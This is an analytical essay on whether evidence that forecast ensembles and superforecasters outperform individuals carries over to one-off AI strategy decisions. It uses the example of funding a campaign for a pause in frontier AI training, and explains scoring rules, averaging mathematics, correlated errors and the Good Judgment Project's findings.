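# Does evidence from forecasting and ensembles apply to one-off decisions about AI strategy?

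## What the claim is and what it would take for it to hold

Forecast aggregation means combining several forecasts of the same quantity, called an ensemble, into one, usually by taking their mean or median. Researchers have found that ensembles usually beat single forecasters, mostly by studying large sets of questions that settled within months. A one-off decision is made once, under conditions that won't recur, and nobody ever observes what the alternatives would have led to. Many decisions about AI strategy are like this, such as which laws to push for or which organisations to fund. Whether the evidence about ensembles applies to them is a question of transfer, meaning whether a method that works on one kind of question also works on another.

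### Karnofsky's argument

In the 2014 GiveWell post *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, used the success of ensembles to defend cluster thinking as a way of making decisions. A sequence thinker breaks a decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs their recommendations against each other, limiting how much the less reliable ones can count. A perspective can be an elaborate model or an observation as crude as "plans like this have gone badly before".

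The styles lead to different conclusions when an uncertain argument produces a very large number. A cluster thinker gives no more weight to a low-certainty argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty than to a low-certainty argument that it is 10 times as promising.

Karnofsky's worked example compares two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research meant to improve the odds of space colonisation. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for both, then cuts A's figure by 50% for overstated evidence and another 50% for doubts about competence. B's figure is cut by 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% for doubts about competence, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the track record of such charities. These cuts leave A with a quarter of its original figure and B with one part in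 8,000. B still comes out ahead in the example, so its raw estimate must have been more than 2,000 times A's. The cluster thinker has the same facts and the same calculation but picks A, because the estimate for B is too uncertain to count for much and the firmer evidence favours A.

One of Karnofsky's reasons for expecting the second style to give better decisions comes from forecasting. He writes that successful prediction systems in finance, software and politics generally combine several models and deliberately keep any one of them from dominating when it contradicts the rest. He quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver, who wrote in *The Signal and the Noise* that considerable evidence favours group forecasts over individual ones, and that he worries whenever his own forecast is far from his competitors'. Silver also reports a remark by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied expert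 political forecasts, that "foxes", who have many small ideas, can often do alone what would otherwise take a whole group of "hedgehogs", who have one big idea. Karnofsky adds that if one component of a quantitative prediction system differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the likely explanation would be a coding error.

That passage extends Silver's evidence, which is about groups of people, in two steps. Tetlock's remark applies it to one person's thinking, and Karnofsky then moves from forecasts to judgments about what to do.

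The GiveWell post claims only that cluster thinking leads to "better decisions", not that it leads to "correct beliefs". In the charity example, the cluster thinker chooses A without deciding how likely space colonisation is or what it would be worth. This makes the claim harder to test than it looks, because researchers can check a probability against what happened, but to check a decision they would also need to know what the other option would have led to.

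He also argues that a long chain of reasoning fails if a single link is badly wrong, which would be true even if nothing transferred from forecasting. His example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for signing up for cryonics, which gives ten propositions probabilities of 50 to 80% each. The calculation is useless if one of them deserved a probability of one in 100,000. But he considers sequence thinking better for generating new ideas, and for the kind of deep understanding that lets someone make good predictions in radically unfamiliar contexts. That concession makes it awkward to apply his argument to AI strategy, since the context is arguably about as unfamiliar as any.

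Two commenters under the post challenged the analogy more directly. Robert Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking improves the median outcome, or accuracy on a yes-or-no question, but that its rarer failures come when the most is at stake, so the average outcome could get worse. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that several of his examples show sequence thinking going wrong in expectation too. Owen Cotton-Barratt questioned where the weights would come from. Machine learning has methods for combining models, but people choosing between charities generally lack training data they trust. They may have data for the parts of a causal model but none for the whole, because they want to predict something nobody has been able to measure.

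### A campaign for a pause

Some funders, for example, must decide whether to back a campaign for a pause in training frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. PauseAI, an advocacy organisation with a presence in more than 15 countries, demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development, eventually backed by a binding international treaty. Appealing for money on its behalf in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report that it has spent under $600,000 in three years and will run out of funds in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute's grant notice *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended $200,000 for a separate organisation with a similar message. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, thinks the time left to slow AI is probably short and that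 more money would be useful within weeks rather than months.

The decision is singular, because the funder faces one political moment, with one generation of models, and will never see how the other choice would have gone. It is slow to resolve, because the treaty may take many years or never come, and even a signed treaty would not show whether the money had helped. It may also do harm. Da Rui and Fournes list, among the strongest objections to their own work, that a mass movement could drift, polarise or turn anti-AI and end up "net-negative". The funder therefore faces sign uncertainty, meaning that it doesn't know whether the action does good or harm on balance.

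They answer that much of PauseAI's structure and strategy exists to prevent this. The funder still has to decide how far to believe them.

Da Rui and Fournes name five conditions for an effective pause: a public mandate that makes signing politically rewarding, sufficient agreement among elites, political will in several major governments, a technical framework that is ready to execute, and the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action. A sequence thinker could estimate the probability of each, given the ones before it, and multiply. With an illustrative 50% for each, the result is about 3%. Changing one of them to 5% lowers it to about 0.3%. The sequence thinker would also have to estimate how much good a pause would do and how much of the credit belongs to the campaign, and a guess about either could affect the answer more than all the earlier estimates.

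A cluster thinker would treat that calculation as one input among several, including what informed people think of the campaign, how similar campaigns have fared, and whether the organisation is well run. Capping the calculation's weight guards against exaggerating the size of the effect. The method also guards against getting the sign wrong, but only if the other perspectives get it right. Carl Shulman made a similar point in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He expected that once people made the strongest case for every option, the values would be much closer in absolute size but might still differ in sign.

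### Five steps from the evidence to the decision

Suppose the funder asks a panel of forecasters about the campaign, averages their answers, and gives the record of ensembles as its reason for trusting the result. For the record to support the decision, five things have to be true:

1. Aggregation improves short-range forecasts.
2. The gain survives long forecast horizons, the horizon being the time between a forecast and the settling of its question.
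3. The gain survives unfamiliar subjects, where forecasters have few similar cases to learn from.
4. Skill at predicting events extends to predicting what an action causes.
5. Better probabilities lead to better choices.

Each step can fail on its own. The first would fail if the panel members had all read the same sources and made the same mistake, because averaging would not remove it. The second would fail if an ensemble that predicted next quarter's legislation well did no better than a single forecaster at predicting whether a treaty will exist in 2040.

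The second and third are distinct. A question can be about the near future and still be unprecedented, such as how governments will react next month to a kind of AI incident that has never happened before. It can also be about something ordinary in the distant future, such as the population of Portugal in 2045.

The fourth step is about causes. A panel could correctly predict that governments will sign a treaty without knowing whether the campaign made this more likely. Perhaps campaigns grow when a treaty is already on its way. At the fifth step, a funder could have excellent probabilities for every event on its list and still choose badly, because the choice depended on what the outcomes were worth, or on an outcome nobody had thought to ask about. Karnofsky expects most of the impact of charitable giving to come from factors like this last one.

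Failure also comes in degrees. The advantage of an ensemble might shrink by half at ten years without disappearing, and half an advantage could still be worth having if the panel is cheap. (The list is itself a piece of sequence thinking, with the weakness Karnofsky warns about. At 80% for each step, given the ones before it, the whole chain gets 33%.)

Cluster thinking can skip the middle of the list because it doesn't require probabilities. But the evidence from forecasting consists of scored probabilities, so it supports cluster thinking only by analogy when cluster thinking doesn't use them. That analogy has to hold for the same horizons and the same unfamiliar subjects.

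### How to score a forecast

Researchers need a measure of accuracy to say that an ensemble beats a single forecaster. One such measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that some government endorses a pause by December scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if one does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does.

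Brier (1950), in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*, proposed the score for weather forecasts. He added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double those of the version above. His concern was that forecasters might play the verification system and announce something other than what they believed. The squared gap removes the temptation. If a forecaster's real belief is *q* and the stated probability is *p*, the score to expect is

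(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, and the choice of *p* doesn't affect the second, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the scores that share this property, which are called "strictly proper".

Another proper score is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Of two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. The choice makes little practical difference for middling probabilities but a big one for probabilities near zero, so it matters when scoring forecasts of rare catastrophes. If an event occurs that one forecaster had put at 1% and another at 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores (in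 natural logarithms) are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who had said 0% would get an infinite penalty under the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so which forecaster is "more accurate" sometimes depends on the score.

All such comparisons average scores over many questions. On a single question, if the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores better than one of 60%, even if 60% was the better judgment.

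A good score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. Brier showed the difference with ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

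A longer series of 85 forecasts in the same paper has the opposite fault. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time, and when they put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their high probabilities were far too high. A user who knew this could correct them, but no correction could have made the constant 30% forecast informative.

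A forecaster starts from a reference class, the set of past cases they group an event with, and a base rate, how often the outcome occurred in that class. Brier advised forecasters with no skill to state the climatological probability, which is a base rate for rain. The base rate needn't be exact. A forecaster who had used 20% on those ten occasions instead of the true 30% would have scored 0.44 instead of 0.42.

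For rain, the reference class is fairly obviously the same place at the same time of year. For the pause campaign, the funder could pick protest movements, moratoria on dangerous technologies, arms-control negotiations, or small advocacy groups about to run out of money. These classes may well have very different base rates, so picking one is already a good part of the forecasting. Karnofsky's cluster thinker relies on such a class when counting the track record of charities like A in A's favour. Da Rui and Fournes know that outsiders tend to class movements like theirs as hopeless or unimportant, and they think the outsiders are wrong.

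## What the mathematics of averaging guarantees for a single question

Under the Brier and log scores, the mean of a set of forecasts always scores at least as well as the average of the individual forecasts' scores, whatever the outcome. This holds for every single question, so it applies to a funder who decides only once as well as to forecasts made over many questions.

Suppose three forecasters put the chance that some government endorses a pause by December at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If a government does, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.357. The mean forecast, 0.5, scores 0.25. If no government does, the three individual scores are reversed, so their average is still 0.357 and the mean forecast still scores 0.25.

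This works because the Brier score is convex. If you plot it against the stated probability, the curve bends upward, so a straight line joining two points on the curve lies above it. Averaging the forecasters' scores gives a point above the curve, while scoring their average forecast gives the point on the curve directly below. Mathematicians call the general result Jensen's inequality. For the Brier score, the size of the gap is exact. If the forecasts are *pᵢ*, their mean is *m* and the outcome is *o*, then

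average of (pᵢ − o)² = (m − o)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The last term, 0.107 in the example, is the variance of the forecasts, which measures how much the forecasters disagree. It doesn't depend on the outcome, so the funder can calculate the mean's advantage as soon as the forecasts come in, even if the question will take thirty years to resolve.

The log score is convex too. The three forecasters average 1.03 on it, and their mean forecast scores 0.69. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) reports that most strictly proper scores for yes-or-no events are convex, and names the spherical score as an exception. It also proves that if the score is convex, removing a randomly chosen member from an ensemble can't improve the ensemble's expected score. This holds regardless of who the members are or how good they are.

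Some of the measured success of ensembles therefore follows from arithmetic, which applies to AI strategy as much as to anything else. In *When Consensus Choice Dominates Individualism* (2010), the economist Charles Manski complains that research on consensus forecasts has largely disregarded the relevant result, Jensen's inequality, while looking for other explanations of why averages do well. The principle isn't obvious to people, either. In Larrick and Soll's experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), many participants wrongly thought that averaging two people's estimates would do no better than picking one of the two at random.

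### How much the guarantee is worth

The guarantee compares the mean with a member picked at random, not with the best member. If a government endorses a pause, the forecaster who said 0.9 scores 0.01, far better than the mean's 0.25, and a funder who knew whom to trust should have listened to that person alone. But on AI strategy a funder often has little idea whom to trust, so a random pick is a fairer comparison than it would be for weather forecasts. The mean also never scores worse than the worst member, which is some reassurance to a funder who can choose only once.

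The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the mean is close to the truth. The advantage of averaging equals the disagreement among the forecasters, so a panel whose forecasts are close together gains almost nothing. If three forecasters say 1%, 2% and 3% and the event happens, their average squared error is 0.9605, and the squared error of their mean forecast is 0.9604.

The gain from averaging also depends on the scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event the outcome is 0 or 1, so every probability errs in the same direction and the errors can't cancel. If the score is the absolute distance from the outcome, the forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 miss by 0.5 on average, and so does their mean. The whole advantage under the Brier score comes from squaring, which gives large misses disproportionate weight. Forecasts of a quantity can fall on both sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll call "bracketing",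 so their errors can cancel. If one forecaster expects a treaty in 2030, another expects it in 2040, and governments sign in 2034, the forecasters miss by five years on average but their mean misses by one.

Forecasts can also be averaged in more than one way. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match proper scores to averaging methods. Under a given score, the matching method beats a randomly chosen member by the same amount whichever outcome occurs, and no other method guarantees a larger improvement. The matching method for the Brier score is the plain mean. For the log score, it is the logarithmic pool, which for a yes-or-no event means taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back to a probability.

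In their example, a governor must decide whether to evacuate Miami, and three weather models put the chance of a direct hurricane hit at 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35% and the logarithmic pool is about 31%, so the choice of method would rarely matter. It matters a lot when the probabilities are small. Forecasts of 10%, 1% and 0.1% have a mean of 3.7% and a logarithmic pool of about 1%. Both are certain to get a better log score than a randomly chosen forecast would get on average, but the theorem doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

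The median has a weaker guarantee. Manski notes that it can be no further from the truth than at least half of the forecasts, but its squared error can still be larger than their average squared error. If the forecasts are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and the event happens, the median's squared error is 0.81, while the average for the three forecasts is 0.54.

### Errors that forecasters share

Averaging removes errors that differ between forecasters and leaves the ones they have in common. To see how much this matters, suppose the panel estimates a quantity, such as the net effect of the pause campaign. Each forecaster's error averages zero over many questions and has variance 1, and any two forecasters' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of *n* errors is *n* from the individual variances plus *n*(*n* − 1)*r* from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean's error:

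r + (1 − r)/n

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term but not the first. With 25 forecasters and *r* = 0.6, the error variance is 0.616. If the forecasters were independent, it would be 0.04.

| Correlation *r* | 1 forecaster | 5 forecasters | 25 forecasters | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

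At *r* = 0.6, the 25 forecasters are as informative as 1.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be as informative as 1.7. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, made the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the table, five forecasters with a correlation of 0.3 are more informative than any number with a correlation of 0.6, which suggests that it is worth a funder paying more for a few people who think differently than for a large group who think alike.

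A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, at least for economists. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. For forecasts one to four quarters ahead, they estimated correlations of 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation and 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth, which they attribute to overlapping information. They found that five to ten forecasters capture most of the benefit of averaging. They also show that the formula holds exactly with the average variance and average covariance, so the pairs don't need to be equally correlated.

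This is consistent with the convexity result, since an error variance of 0.616 is still lower than the typical member's 1. The formula, if anything, understates the error of the panel's mean, because it assumes that errors average zero over time. If everyone habitually overrates campaigns by the same amount, the square of that amount is added to the mean's expected squared error, however large the panel.

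### Choices that are yes or no

A funder cares about the effects of a decision, not the Brier score of a forecast. Suppose the true effect of backing the campaign is −1, in some unit of net good, and five advisers estimate it at +3, +2, +1, −1 and −1. Their mean is +0.8. Its squared error is 3.24, which is lower than the advisers' average squared error of 5.8, as the mathematics guarantees.

Suppose the funder backs the campaign whenever the estimate is positive. If it acts on the mean, it is certain to lose 1. If it follows an adviser picked at random, it has a 60% chance of losing 1 and otherwise loses nothing, so its expected loss is 0.6. Averaging therefore makes the decision worse, even though it makes the estimate more accurate. The funder would also back the campaign if it used the median (+1) or a majority vote (three to two in favour).

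The guarantee fails here because the loss isn't convex in the estimate. The loss is 0 for any estimate below zero and 1 for any estimate above it, so moving the estimate from +3 to +0.8 brings it much closer to the truth but doesn't reduce the funder's loss. Averaging also removes the chance of picking an adviser who was right. If the true effect had been +1, averaging the same five estimates would have been the better choice, since acting on the mean would gain 1 and following a random adviser would gain 0.6 in expectation.

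Mattei and Garreau found the same pattern in a medical task. They trained a neural network to tell melanomas from benign lesions, then made an ensemble by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. As they added members, accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and fell on those it would get wrong. The log score improved on both sets, so someone watching only that score would have seen steady improvement even on the melanomas that the ensemble was getting worse at recognising.

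Manski gives conditions under which the guarantee carries over to actions. Intermediate actions must be possible, and the payoff must be concave in the action, which roughly means that returns diminish or stay constant. If these conditions hold and everyone wants the same thing, the mean of the actions people would have chosen separately does at least as well as those actions do on average, whatever the true situation is. His examples include farmers deciding how intensively to plant before they know the crop price. He contrasts exercise, which a patient can do at any intensity, with a diseased organ, which a surgeon can either repair or replace.

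A grant is more like exercise, because the funder can choose its size. If three of the five advisers would give $200,000 and two would give nothing, their average recommendation is $120,000. If the harm is proportional to the money, granting that amount loses 0.6. Following a random adviser loses the same on average, while acting on the mean estimate is certain to lose 1. So a funder who worries that a grant might do more harm than good has some reason to average the advisers' recommended grants instead of their estimates.

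The concavity condition can easily fail, though. An organisation about to run out of money may need some minimum sum to survive, so 60% of the grant could have much less than 60% of the effect. And some decisions about AI strategy are all-or-nothing, such as whether to endorse a bill. For choices between two treatments, Manski considers giving each treatment to some of the patients so that no single mistake affects everyone, but a funder with one campaign and one political opportunity can't spread its risk this way.

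### When most of the panel is wrong

The best-known mathematical result about yes-or-no choices is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. He wanted to show that larger juries are better. Each juror votes for one of two options, one of which is correct, and the majority decides. If the jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that a majority is right rises towards 100% as the jury grows. (Even numbers cause some trouble because of ties.)

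With 25 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. But the theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than a single voter when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. The funder would then do better to ask one voter than to follow the majority. If the funder knew the voters were worse than a coin toss, it would be better still to do the opposite of what the majority recommends.

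Voters can easily be worse than a coin toss on a particular question while being good in general. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a fundamental tension between assuming voters are competent and assuming they are independent. For example, suppose voters share evidence. On 80% of questions it points the right way and each voter is right 70% of the time, while on the other 20% it is misleading and each voter is right 20% of the time. Overall, each voter is right 60% of the time, as before. But the majority of a very large group is right on 80% of the questions and wrong on the rest, and adding more voters can't help.

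Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, but reject the stronger one that huge groups are infallible, which they call an artifact of unjustified premises. In the example, going from one voter to a very large group raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, which fits both claims. That increase helps someone facing a long series of such questions. It also helps someone facing only one, provided that 80% fairly describes their chance of facing a question with good evidence. For a question as unusual as how a pause campaign will affect AI policy, it is hard to say where that figure would come from.

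### What the funder can't learn from one case

The funder would need to know the size of the shared error to judge how far to trust the panel's mean. The funder can see how much the panelists disagree, but an error that everyone shares moves all the estimates together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Close agreement therefore doesn't show that the mean is accurate.

Suppose 25 estimates of the campaign's effect have a variance of 0.4 around their mean. Independent forecasters with an error variance of 0.4 would typically produce about that much spread, but so would forecasters whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The funder therefore couldn't tell from the estimates alone which panel it had hired. The mean would have an error variance of 0.016 for the independent panel and 0.616 for the correlated one, about 38 times as large. If the mean estimate is +1,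 the errors follow a bell curve and the funder had no prior view, then the chance that the campaign does harm is practically zero with the independent panel and about 10% with the correlated one.

Waiting for the outcome wouldn't settle it either. Diebold and colleagues could estimate correlations because they had more than fifty years of the forecasters' quarterly errors. A single question gives one error per forecaster, and all of these errors contain the same draw of the shared part. If everyone was too optimistic by 2, that could be a typical shared error or a rare one. The funder won't have even these errors, because nobody will observe the campaign's effect.

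The funder could estimate the correlation from the same people's errors on other questions, but would then have to assume that it carries over to this one, which is the transfer problem again. The funder could also estimate it by judgment. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested how well people make such estimates and found that experience with the variables and training both help somewhat. Here, though, experience would mean having seen many errors of the relevant kind.

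The funder could ask the panel members what they have read, whom they have talked to and which assumptions they share. This would take little effort and would probably be worth doing, especially since some critics say that forecasters of AI risk share biases. If 20 of the 25 had relied on the same two reports, the funder would have good reason to think *r* was high, but would still have to judge whether the reports were right.

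## What short-range forecasting tournaments measured

Researchers can score the same people on many questions about other subjects, and so learn what the funder can't learn about advisers from a single campaign. Much of the evidence that people cite for ensembles, and for thinking like a fox, comes from two projects that Philip Tetlock helped lead.

### Expert Political Judgment

From 1987 to 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts, and in 2005 he published the results in the book *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions, on subjects from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the risk of war between countries. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).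 The expert rated the chance of each from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. The project concentrated on questions that would settle in one, three or five years, according to *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper by Tetlock and co-authors.

Tetlock also scored simple rules on the same questions. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists some of the book's results, on a measure where higher is better:

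| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical time-series models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

Extrapolation here means assuming that the recent trend in a particular case will continue. The models in the first row predict a variable from its own earlier values and those of other variables. On average, they explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while even the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%.

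Foxes beat hedgehogs by 0.04, and did better than random guessing while hedgehogs did worse. The best models beat foxes by 0.055, so anyone with suitable data would have gained more by replacing a fox with a model than by replacing a hedgehog with a fox. A funder considering the pause campaign has no such data, so comparing foxes with hedgehogs is more useful. Hedgehogs also did worse inside their own fields than outside them, which is a reason to be careful with a specialist who has one big theory about AI.

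Karnofsky uses foxes to extend his argument from groups of people to one person's thinking, but the evidence for that step is fairly weak. Tetlock identified foxes with a questionnaire. He didn't make anyone think like a fox, and people who already do may differ from hedgehogs in other ways. He did try to open experts' minds by showing them several alternative scenarios before they made forecasts. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their scores stayed the same. Foxes' scores got worse, apparently because they gave too much weight to unlikely possibilities. A cluster thinker who collects many perspectives on a campaign could easily make the same mistake.

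The project also didn't test ensembles of people. The experts worked alone, which Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes as hardly ideal for forecasting. They were also anonymous and had no prize to win. Tetlock didn't conclude that people should ignore experts. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said that using the book as a reason to ignore expert opinion on Brexit was a dangerous misreading.

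### The Good Judgment Project

In his introduction to Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that the US intelligence community responded to the book by investing heavily in finding ways to improve accuracy. Its research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five university-based teams competed to give the best probabilities for world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

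More than 9,000 people answered about 600 questions over the project's four years. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) analysed 303 of the yes-or-no questions and found forecasts from 1 to 549 days ahead. Most horizons were much shorter than 549 days. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 199 questions of the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012.

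The project was also a set of experiments. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to one of three kinds of training and one of three ways of working. Some volunteers had no training, some learned to imagine a wider range of scenarios, and some learned to use reference classes, average several estimates and avoid common biases. They worked alone, or alone with a view of the crowd's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25. Both courses took about 45 minutes, and both improved accuracy, though the one on probability helped more. (The scenario course also taught people to keep their probabilities consistent, which may be why it succeeded where Tetlock's earlier exercise had failed.)

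In the second year, the researchers kept the probability course and the teams. They also put the 60 best performers from the first year, about the top 2%, in five elite teams and called them superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues give these average scores for forecasts made at different stages of a question, counting only questions open for at least a month. They use Brier's original scale, on which lower is better and always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

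| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved the scores of people working alone by about 8%, and working in a team improved untrained people's scores by 17% in the first week and 38% in the last. These are individual scores, before any aggregation. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that forecasters did better when they interacted than when they worked separately, even though discussion might be expected to make their errors more alike, so that averaging helps less.

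The superforecasters' advantage is harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't choose them at random. They had better records, but they also had better teammates and a flattering title, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Tetlock and colleagues ask how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the title. Still, luck can't explain most of the superforecasters' advantage. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that accuracy in consecutive years had a correlation of 0.65 across all forecasters.

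For a one-off decision, the first column matters most. Tournament rankings average a forecaster's score over all the days a question is open, so they reward people who keep updating as the answer becomes clearer. A funder who must choose in October can't use a forecast made in the question's last week. In the first week, ordinary forecasters, with or without training or a team, did only modestly better than someone who always said 50%, but superforecasters already had a large advantage.

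A better method can also lose on a particular question. In September 2011, the researchers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. These scores are about what steady forecasts of 15% and 19% would have earned. Training was still worthwhile because the trained teams won over the whole set of questions, but a funder who decides only once has no other questions to make up for a loss.

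### Weighting and extremizing

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and letting them work in teams or prediction markets each gave an advantage of roughly 10%. Better statistical aggregation added another 35% over an unweighted average of the forecasts. The project's best methods beat the official benchmark by 60%. That benchmark was itself an ensemble, the unweighted average of forecasts from a control group whose members worked alone without training.

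This makes the tournament better evidence for a carefully built ensemble than for averaging alone. By Kokotajlo's account, individual superforecasters beat the control group's average by about 60% in the first two years, while the project's own aggregate beat it by 78% in the second. A funder who could identify a superforecaster would have done better to follow that person than the average of a large untrained crowd, and better still to follow an aggregate that gave more weight to people with good records.

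Martin's version of such an aggregate uses only the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question and gives more weight to people who have been accurate and who update often. It then "extremizes" the result, which means pushing it away from 50%. If the weighted average is *p*, the final forecast is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

with *a* = 1.5. An average of 70% becomes 78%.

The reason to extremize is that forecasters may each have different evidence. If several people say 70% for unrelated reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them. If they all say 70% because they read the same report, 70% is already the right summary. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that the adjustment should depend on how diverse the forecasters' viewpoints are. *Calibration Training App* reproduces a passage of the interview in which he says it wasn't a good idea to extremize the judgments of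 superforecaster teams and advises care with any group whose members already share their information well.

Extremizing an average forecast from 70% to 78% improves the Brier score only if events with that average happen more than about 74% of the time. Researchers can check this with hundreds of settled questions, but the funder can't check it with one. An expert whom Kokotajlo interviewed thought later data suggested that the tournament's success with extremizing was a fluke, and Kokotajlo expects the method to bring small gains most of the time and big losses occasionally. Martin's aggregate separated events from non-events better than the alternatives he tried, but his measure depends only on the order of the forecasts, which extremizing doesn't change. His result therefore supports the weights but doesn't test the extremizing.

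The adjustment matters most for small probabilities. With the same exponent, a 1% chance of catastrophe becomes 0.1%. If the panel members had all relied on the same few arguments, the formula would make this reduction without any new evidence. A funder who borrowed the tournament's method for AI risk should probably leave out the adjustment.

### What the questions had in common

The tournament's questions shared several features, and the researchers needed some of them more than others.

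- The wording was precise. Scoring depends on this. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that nobody may be able to judge a vague forecast afterwards, especially one about distant circumstances or technologies.
- They settled within about a year. Scoring requires only that a question settles eventually, and Tetlock had earlier waited five years. But the researchers couldn't have picked superforecasters after one year, or weighted people by their records, without prompt answers. Short horizons were a convenience for measuring accuracy and a necessity for the methods that improved it most.
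- The status quo was known, and often there was a record of similar events. This was convenient. It gave forecasters a base rate to start from, as with clashes at sea, but a question about something unprecedented can have an equally clear answer.
- The forecasters couldn't affect the outcome. The design needed this, because otherwise a good score might reflect influence instead of foresight. A volunteer on a website had no say in whether Berlusconi resigned.
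- The answers were uncertain but not remote. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. This was convenient too, since it takes a great many questions to tell good forecasters of rare events from bad ones.

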